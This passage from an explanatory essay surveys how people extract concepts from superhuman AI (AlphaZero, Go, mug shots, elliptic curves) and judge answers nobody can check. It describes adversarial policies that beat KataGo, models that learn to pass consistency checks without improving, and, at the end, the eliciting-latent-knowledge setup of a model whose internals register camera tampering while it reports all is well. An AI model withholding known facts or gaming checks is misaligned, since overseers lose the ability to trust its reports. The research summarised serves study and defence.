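They found the weights with the help of AlphaZero's search. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations and chooses one. If it chose that continuation because of some concept, the concept's score should be higher along it than along the continuations it rejected. The researchers therefore looked for

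the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after t moves of the chosen continuation and of a rejected one. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and minimising it sets most of them to zero, so that the concept involves only a few of the network's numbers. (Taken literally, a list of zeros would satisfy these conditions, so the calculation must exclude it in some way.) If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is the other way round.

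Suppose three of the network's numbers are 5, 2 and 1 after the chosen move and 3, 2 and 4 after a rejected one. A positive weight on the first number alone scores the chosen move higher, but so do many other sets of weights. Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice of weights by comparing the chosen continuation with several rejected ones that branched off at different points.

Many of the resulting lists are useless, familiar or specific to one position, so the researchers filtered them.

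1. They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version's choice is more likely to reflect something that it learned late in training.
2. They tested whether a weaker network could learn the concept. They collected more positions that fit the same weights, called prototypes, and took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in them. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
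3. They tested for novelty. They collected the network's numbers for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, then tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main patterns in each collection. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived the last two steps. In a useful comparison during the second step, the weaker network improved much less when the researchers trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The novelty test is less convincing because both collections consist of AlphaZero's internal numbers. It therefore compares the positions that arise in the two sets of games rather than the ideas grandmasters know. A grandmaster may know an idea that seldom appears in play because opponents prevent it.

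### Testing the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part. The 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but neither version identifies their individual scores. Each grandmaster first tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last stages and never named the concepts.

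| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.) Together, the grandmasters went from 25 to 47 per cent.

In one puzzle, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves it further, to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster had played the natural move and called AlphaZero's move "clever". On this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out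 of four.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper reports a standard error of 0.12. But the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these counts. The improvement is probably not just luck, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

A more serious weakness is that the human test had no control group. The researchers gave the weaker network random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison, but they didn't do the same with grandmasters. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only that strange-looking moves tended to be right in this experiment, rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players of this strength search for such moves anyway. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. However, the 2023 version reports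 that in the last stage grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, so the scores may miss some of what they learned.

Even the successful lessons did not produce a rule anyone could state. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and admit it is unclear exactly what the bishop concept's puzzles have in common. But AlphaZero's choice in this example depends on whether one pawn has moved one square, which is a finer distinction than the usual advice against giving up a queen for lesser pieces, since that advice treats a great many exchanges alike. Some of that distinction may come from searching ahead rather than from anything stored in the network.

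### How professional Go changed

Go provides evidence from many more players. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to judge each move by its effect on the player's chance of winning. The players' decisions improved significantly after such programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common and, according to *Computers and chess masters*, greater novelty was now associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that the study found a marked increase in new openings between 2018 and 2021.

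The programs seem to have caused the improvement in Go play. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free program came out in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved more. In a natural experiment, Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

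It is harder to tell how much the players understood. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero, and suggests that people are copying the program's solutions and passing them on. Someone who memorises a program's opening will play moves that no human had played before, and another program will rate those moves highly, even if the player doesn't know why they work. The chess study dealt with this problem by testing the grandmasters on new positions.

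### Naming what judges respond to

In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home, and is supposed to base that decision on the risk the defendant poses. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a neural network to predict these decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from the defendant's mug shot alone. They claim that a face predicts the judge's decision, not that it predicts how the defendant will behave.

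| Information | Variation in judges' decisions explained |
|---|---|
| People's guesses from the mug shots | 0.25% |
| Known features, such as age, sex, race and apparent trustworthiness | 1.6% |
| The network's prediction | 3.3% |
| All of these together | 3.8% |

The figures are low because judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information. Even so, detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predictions, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. The network's predictions evidently relied on something that neither psychologists nor ordinary people had noticed, and Ludwig and Mullainathan developed a procedure for putting it into words.

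1. They trained a second system to generate realistic mug shots.
2. They used it to alter an artificial face gradually, so that the predicted chance of detention rose or fell while the image remained a believable face. In one pair, the prediction went from 13 to 41 per cent. Changing the pixels without this restriction produced images that no longer looked like faces.
3. They showed 54 people 50 such pairs each, asked which defendant was more likely to be detained, and told them the answer each time. The participants began close to chance and reached 67 per cent after 30 pairs.
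4. They asked the participants to describe the difference. Nearly 40 per cent said that one face was better groomed.
5. They asked 343 other people to rate 32,881 real mug shots for grooming, and confirmed that the ratings were related to the network's predictions.
6. They repeated the process with a new network trained on pairs of defendants matched for grooming. This time the participants noticed how heavy or round the face was.

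Ludwig and Mullainathan did not name the features themselves, because researchers might read their own ideas into the images, as people do with ink blots. They also tested the procedure on a familiar feature, age. When they altered faces to look older, participants picked the older face 97.8 per cent of the time, and 81.5 per cent of the descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well groomed or heavy-faced. The average detention rate was 23.3 per cent, and it differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least groomed quarters of defendants and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced quarters. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern. In a laboratory experiment, participants playing judges were also more likely to detain a defendant after the researchers had randomly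 altered the face to look less groomed or less heavy. This suggests that the features influence decisions, but the participants were not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have established the cause.

The named features explain only part of the variation in the network's predictions. Grooming alone accounts for 2.5 per cent. The previously known features account for 22.3 per cent, and adding grooming and people's guesses raises this to 23.6 per cent. More than three-quarters of the variation therefore remained unexplained after the first round. Some of it may be prediction error, and the second feature explains a further part. In their research on gambles, Peterson and colleagues did not need to name features because they built the form of existing theories into their networks.

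### From an altered picture to a measurement

In their study of sudden cardiac death, Obermeyer and colleagues altered ECGs in much the same way, then reduced the new shape to two simple averages. Calculating these averages doesn't require the network, so doctors anywhere can test the new sign on their own patients.

This study concerns a physical outcome, while the mug-shot study concerned a human decision. The researchers identified the shape themselves, so they could have read too much into the altered ECGs. But the shape also predicted dangerous heart rhythms in American patients, which would be unlikely if the researchers had imagined it.

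### Waves in the arithmetic of elliptic curves

The clearest case comes from mathematics. An elliptic curve is a curve with an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1. Its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in which x and y are fractions. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many such solutions, and a curve of higher rank has infinitely many. The rank is often hard to calculate. It is much easier to choose a prime number p and count the solutions in which only the remainders on division by p matter. Mathematicians record the result as

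aₚ = p + 1 − Nₚ

where Nₚ is the number of solutions, including one extra point "at infinity". For the curve above and p = 5, there are eight ordinary solutions and the extra one, so a₅ = 6 − 9 = −3.

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had shown that standard machine learning methods could predict a curve's rank from a list of these numbers. Some connection was to be expected, because since the 1960s mathematicians have had evidence that curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions and therefore lower values of aₚ. With Alexey Pozdnyakov, the three then looked more closely at the data behind the predictions. In *Murmurations of elliptic curves* (2022), they took many curves with the same rank and similar conductors (a measure of a curve's complexity) and calculated

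average at p = (1/n) Σ aₚ(E)

where the sum runs over the n curves E in the group. As p increased, the averages rose and fell in waves that differed from one rank to another. They named the pattern after the murmurations of starlings, which move across the sky in waves.

*Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) describes murmurations as a subtle correlation that appears only in a sufficiently large family of curves or similar objects. Andrew Sutherland's extensive computations clarified the pattern and indicated that it also occurs in other families. Nina Zubrilina then proved that it exists for a large class of modular forms, which are functions closely related to elliptic curves. Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form, but most modular forms do not come from such curves, so her proof does not settle the case of the curves alone. Mathematicians are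 still studying that case, for example in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025).

Zubrilina's proof means the pattern no longer depends on the machine learning that led to it. The waves appear only when someone averages over thousands of curves, which removes detail, so murmurations are not a case of a machine retaining detail that people discard. Anyone with the data could have drawn the same graph. The predictor's success drew attention to a simple generalisation that people had missed, much as Breiman's forest had pointed to a single useful variable among the hepatitis patients.

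### Whether people need to see inside the model

Clever Hans was a horse in early 20th-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, until a psychologist found that it was responding to its questioners' unintended movements. Researchers often use the horse's name for predictors that rely on shortcuts. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), by the philosopher Florian Boge, addresses the opposite case, in which a network may succeed because it responds to features that do matter but for which people have no concept. Scientists could then make successful predictions without understanding why the predictions succeed.

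Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is a lack of evidence connecting the two, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than the model's complexity. Doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a skin lesion is related to cancer, so a network that classifies lesions can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces lacks this kind of support.

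The networks that detect race in X-rays show how the two views differ. On Sullivan's view, the priority is to find out whether the signal comes from patients' bodies or from the way hospitals take and process the images. Even if the signal came from the body, Boge's problem would remain, because radiologists would still have no concept for it.

Sullivan's question seems more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a predictor. The hospital registry in Taiwan, for example, gave doctors a reason to think that the ECG network detects a risk of faulty rhythms rather than general frailty, and nobody needed to know about the new shape to make that comparison. Naming a feature can still help answer her question, because other researchers can measure it in new places. Chess is a better example for Boge, because Schut and colleagues could not name the concepts behind AlphaZero's moves without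 oversimplifying, even though nobody doubts that the moves are connected with winning.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) suggests why people usually extract only pieces of what a model has found. His fractured understanding hypothesis is that networks often capture real regularities, but in many fragments that each work in a limited range and do not match the natural variables of the subject. If he is right, researchers who ask what a network has found should often expect a long list of partial answers instead of one principle. The two rounds of the mug-shot study fit this hypothesis, but they are not much evidence.

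### Failed and partial extractions

These cases probably give too favourable an impression, because researchers who extract nothing new usually have no paper to publish. Nobody appears to have counted the failed attempts, but some are reported in studies whose main result was something else. The researchers who predicted knee pain could not say which features of the X-ray their network used. Gichoya and colleagues filtered, cropped and blurred their X-rays without finding the signal for race. The search for a law of gravity in the orbit network returned five false formulas, even though the researchers knew what a correct answer would look like.

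Ludwig and Mullainathan list several ways their procedure could fail. The network may find nothing new, the image generator may be unable to represent what the network finds, or people may be unable to notice or describe the difference. Only in the last case would the structure be beyond human grasp, and even then other people might notice it, or a better way of presenting the images might reveal it. A feature that people can name describes a network's behaviour in general and may not explain a particular prediction. This is one reason for interest in reporters, which are components trained to answer questions about what a predictor has detected.

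An extracted feature can also seem to capture everything the network learned when it captures only part of it. One way to check is to add the feature to the old human rule and calculate the new rule's completeness on held-out data, using the old rule as the baseline instead of the naive guess, and the network as the upper benchmark instead of the best possible predictor.

In the invented group of patients used earlier, the old rule's Brier score was 0.24 and the best predictor's was 0.15. If doctors learned a new sign from the network and their score improved to 0.21, they would have recovered a third of its advantage but would still depend on the network for the rest.

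## Judging answers that nobody can check directly

Learned predictors could be especially useful on questions whose answers nobody can yet check directly, such as what the climate will be in 2080 or how a drug would bind to a protein that no laboratory has made. People have to judge these answers by indirect evidence. They can look at how the system did on questions that people could check, whether its answers contradict each other and whether other systems agree with it. Sometimes an answer also comes with a proof that is easier to check than it was to find.

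### How much a clean record supports

Suppose people choose n of a system's answers at random, check them and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

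p ≈ 3/n

With 300 correct answers out of 300, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 per cent. A system that was wrong 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of answering all 300 correctly. A single mistake would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Ruling out an error rate above one in a million takes three million correct answers in a row.

The bound applies only to the pool of questions that the checkers sampled from. Suppose a system gets 0.1 per cent of ordinary questions wrong and 30 per cent of hard ones, and the checkers can verify only ordinary questions. The system has about a 74 per cent chance of answering 300 ordinary questions without an error. If half of the unchecked questions are hard, its error rate on them all is about 15 per cent, fifteen times the bound. Checking more ordinary questions would tighten the bound and make it even more misleading.

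The unchecked cases can also differ from the checked ones without being harder, for example if someone used the imaginary letter-detecting program on X-rays from a new hospital. And 300 answers are much weaker evidence if they all depend on the same event, as when one heatwave breaks temperature records at thousands of grid points.

Forecasting tournaments, in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, now provide long records for language models. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, describe forecasting systems built on these models as competitive with expert human forecasters. This is a recent change, since they also cite a tournament report from May 2025 titled "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". In their own test, GPT-5.1, by then no longer a leading model, had access to news searches and got a Brier score of 0.152 (lower is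 better) on questions released between May and July 2026. Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

Those questions came from prediction markets and regularly updated datasets, and they had to resolve within months for anyone to score the forecasts. The result is good evidence about similar questions in the near future, but much weaker evidence about events in 2050, because a forecaster can do well over a few months by assuming that most things will stay roughly as they are.

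### Known worlds and reliable methods

According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, who led the research on taxi routes and planetary orbits, hopes researchers will use tests like the inductive bias probe on worlds whose rules they know. If a system does well there, we can have more faith in its predictions where nobody knows the truth.

This inference requires the unknown world to resemble the known ones in the ways that matter for learning. Someone predicting drug binding will also use a different network from the one trained on simulated orbits, so a good result on orbits supports a way of building and training networks more than any particular network. Even that support may not carry over, since the short history that made a transformer compute forces in one simulated world would not have worked in another.

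A failure on a system whose laws are already known is easier to interpret. If a method can't recover the law of gravity from millions of clean, simulated orbits, we have little reason to expect it to recover an unknown law from noisy measurements. It might still predict well on cases like those in its training data.

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain that process. People trust their eyesight and memory without knowing how they work, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They named four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: tests of the program against known solutions and measurements, checks on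 whether the results hold when the assumptions change, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and experts' knowledge of the field.

None of these requires anyone to follow the calculation, so the argument also applies to neural networks. But experts can contribute less there, because nobody wrote the rules that a trained network uses. In a climate simulation, people wrote the equations and can say when they should hold.

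Reliabilism also faces the generality problem. A process can be described in many ways, and its reliability depends on which description we choose. A COVID-19 detector may be very reliable as a method of classifying X-rays from two hospitals but unreliable as a method of diagnosing COVID-19. Even if a reliable process is enough, someone with a new patient still has to decide which description applies, and this is the same problem as deciding whether the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones.

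### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict its replies. Using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, the attacker learned to win more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

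Even amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo by exploiting a kind of position, rare in ordinary games, in which KataGo misjudges the safety of a large group of its own stones and loses them. Human experts have learned the same strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt among the other programs with this weakness.

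More calculation helps KataGo resist the attack, but only slowly. Researchers measure calculation in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits, yet the attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo used 10 million.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training, and the retrained program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against it. They also tried a defence in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The results in the table come from their paper, except the 27 per cent, which comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research.

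| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023, against a different kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more examples in its training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

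Even 512 visits are enough for superhuman play. The separately trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the program it beat.

After the nine rounds, the defended program almost always beat the earlier attackers but lost to variations on the same strategy. People find these variations hard to tell apart and about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs readily learn to recognise the dangerous shape, while what the network learns about one version does not carry over smoothly to the next. Here a coarse human category predicts better than the network's finer distinctions, because the differences the category ignores have little effect on who wins.

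Researchers disagree about the cause. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, suspected that such networks have trouble with patterns that cover much of the board, so they added transformer layers, which can connect distant points directly. Across 24 games from the original attack, their measure of the attack's likelihood of success fell from 70 to 24 per cent. However, these games came from an existing attacker, and Tseng's defences also did well until someone trained a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues had also built a strong program from transformer layers alone, and it lost to the same type of attack. They think self-play is the more likely cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never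 have to correct a mistake that both sides make.

Results from ordinary games cannot bound the error rate here, because the attacker chooses which positions arise. The same is true wherever someone gains from a system's mistakes, as in fraud detection. Average accuracy can also mislead when there is no opponent. If a chemist has a predictor score a million molecules and then makes the ten with the highest scores, those ten will tend to be ones the predictor overrates, so its average accuracy over the million will overstate its accuracy on those ten.

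### Contradictory answers

When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) based a set of tests on this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They chose questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and checked whether a system's answers were related in that way too. For example, a system that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage.

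Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They changed positions in ways that should leave the rating the same, or almost the same.

| Change | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's own recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% |
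| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, as we would expect from such a strong player, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When the researchers deliberately searched for contradictory positions instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many failures.

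GPT-4 was much less consistent when it forecast events. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite missed a total of 100 per cent by more than 20 points in 11 per cent of cases. It did worst on Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B happens. It failed this check badly in 59 per cent of cases. Telling it to consider the opposite question as well reduced the large failures on opposites to 3 per cent, but large differences between its answers to reworded versions of the same question became more common.

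Newer models do better on the simplest checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two of them, including a check that bitcoin isn't rated more likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000. Yet Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 still contradicted itself in 2026. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 0.2 (root mean square). The researchers asked each question separately, so the model could find different news and reason differently each time. That may explain why the results differ, because the bitcoin check compares outcomes of a single event.

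### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by how much money someone could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 50 per cent and its opposite 60 per cent, and will buy bets at those prices. Someone could sell the forecaster a £1 bet on each for £1.10 in total, and would have to pay out only £1 whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues use a more elaborate betting market, in which the guaranteed profit from probabilities p for an event and q for its opposite is

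−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This is zero when p and q add up to 1, and about 0.01 for the example. They counted any larger profit as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed on 58 per cent of the pairs they made from prediction-market questions.

The researchers then compared forecasters and found that the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate. On one set of questions, failures on a check of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. If this relationship held for long-range questions, people could estimate a forecaster's accuracy years before the events. But the correlation varied greatly. For a check that compared the probabilities of an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. The researchers tested only a few forecasters, and part of the relationship may exist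 because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's probabilities to remove one kind of contradiction. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency check for that kind, but they did not reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. The researchers also note that a forecaster can pass several checks by answering 50 per cent to every question.

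In the 50 and 60 per cent example, the nearest consistent pair of forecasts is 45 and 55 per cent. Moving to that pair lowers the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it does not. Repairing the contradiction helps either way, but only slightly, because it adds no information about the event. For someone who cares only about the original question, moving from 50 to 45 per cent makes the forecast worse if the event happens.

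Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts. In the table, negative numbers are improvements. The last column covers sets of probabilities that should add up to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model, trained to review related forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
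| Moving to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model with no special training for the task | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every contradiction the researchers measured but made the forecasts less accurate. The method at the top improved accuracy most, although some contradictions remained. Its improvement fell to 2.7 per cent when it had no access to the reasoning, so most of its advantage seems to come from combining the evidence behind several forecasts.

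*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several studies that trained language models to give more coherent probabilities. The more developers train for coherence, the less a user can infer from it, because a model can learn to pass the checks without learning more about the world. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a second system could keep inventing new checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no contradiction does not mean there are no errors.

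### When several models agree

People often ask several language models the same question and trust the answer if the models agree. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, they measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong.

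| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Unsurprisingly, models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. Some of this may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models would then give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Shared training text is another likely cause, because a misconception common on the internet will reach every model trained on internet text.

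Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models share errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated and they choose wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 98 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that when one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and that they choose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of their joint mistakes, as on Helm. An answer they agree on is then right only 92 per cent of the time. That is still better than one model alone, but the error rate is about four times as high as when mistakes are unrelated.

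Adding more models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. The models' mistakes reinforced each other, whereas weak players' mistakes in the chess experiments on voting were varied enough to cancel out.

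Shared errors also affect the common practice of using one language model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also marked down more accurate models when they were right and it was wrong. Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, since two incompatible answers can't both be right and a person then knows which answers to check.

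### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Factorising a large number can take years of computing, while multiplying the factors to check the result takes a moment. In such cases, it doesn't matter how a system found the answer or whether anyone understands its methods.

Mathematicians can check some proofs in a similar way. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write out proofs in enough detail for a computer to confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying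 it took another 17.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The claimed results include a resolution of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. An independent group of mathematicians advised on the release but has not endorsed the findings. Most results came from one fixed procedure, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes exceptions, including the result related to the Riemann hypothesis, whose write-up was edited by a person.

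Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have machine-checked proofs. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Infobae reports that outside experts found the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit.

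Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4 per cent, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because mathematicians have not yet checked most of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, whose computations helped to clarify murmurations, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about results without a Lean proof. If experts thoroughly checked 60 randomly chosen unformalised results and found no errors, they could use the 3/n bound to put the error rate for the whole unformalised group below about 5 per cent.

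Checking even 60 would be a lot of work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it labelled at least one of the best-known results a hallucination. That answer is weak evidence about whether the result is correct, because a model that could not have found a proof may also be unable to judge it.

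Lean can check a formal proof even if nobody can follow the manuscript, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose a theorem describes all fluids with a certain property, and a mistake in the definition means that no fluid can have that property. The theorem is then trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Checking a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof, though it can still require an expert.

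Predictions about patients or the weather can rarely be proved, because they depend on facts about the world as well as on logic. The closest substitute for a proof is to turn the answer into something people can measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the new sign in ECGs.

### Which evidence suits which question

The table ranks these grounds from strongest to weakest by how much a favourable result supports a system's answer. The ranking is approximate, because a short record can provide less support than a long and determined search for failures.

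| Favourable result | Where it is most useful | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A computer or a person verifies the answer itself | Mathematics, software, puzzles | The formal statement may not match the intended question |
| A long record on a random sample of the same kind of case | Routine predictions, such as tomorrow's weather | Conditions change, or someone chooses the cases |
| Skilled attackers search for failures and find none | Systems with opponents, such as fraud detectors | A new attacker may succeed |
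| Success on easier questions or in worlds with known rules | Scientific predictions that nobody can test yet | The new domain may differ in a way that matters |
| Agreement between separately developed systems | Questions of fact with no answer key | The systems may have learned the same mistake |
| Consistent answers to related questions | Long-range forecasts | A system can be consistent and know nothing |

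Consistency ranks last as evidence of accuracy because a forecaster can pass many of the checks by always answering 50 per cent. But contradictory answers prove an error even when nobody knows the truth. Consistency checks are also among the cheapest tests, so it makes sense to run them first and reject the worst systems before spending money on other tests.

For a forecast about 2050, the first two grounds are unavailable and the others are weak, so people can identify bad forecasters much more easily than good ones. They can test some of a forecaster's reasoning sooner by asking for predictions about the next few years that rest on it. Someone who expects a technology to transform an industry by 2050 should be able to say what its costs and sales will be in 2028. If those predictions fail, there is less reason to believe the long-range one, though success supports the reasoning only as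 far as it has been tested.

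## Getting a truthful report from a model whose concepts differ from ours

A system with a good record and consistent answers can still leave out something important. For example, its internal calculations may represent the fact that someone has tampered with a camera, while it answers yes to "Is everything all right?" If people could reliably extract such facts, they would depend less on indirect evidence about the system's answers.

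Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. They use "latent knowledge" to mean facts that a model's internal state reflects but people cannot observe for themselves.

### The guarded vault

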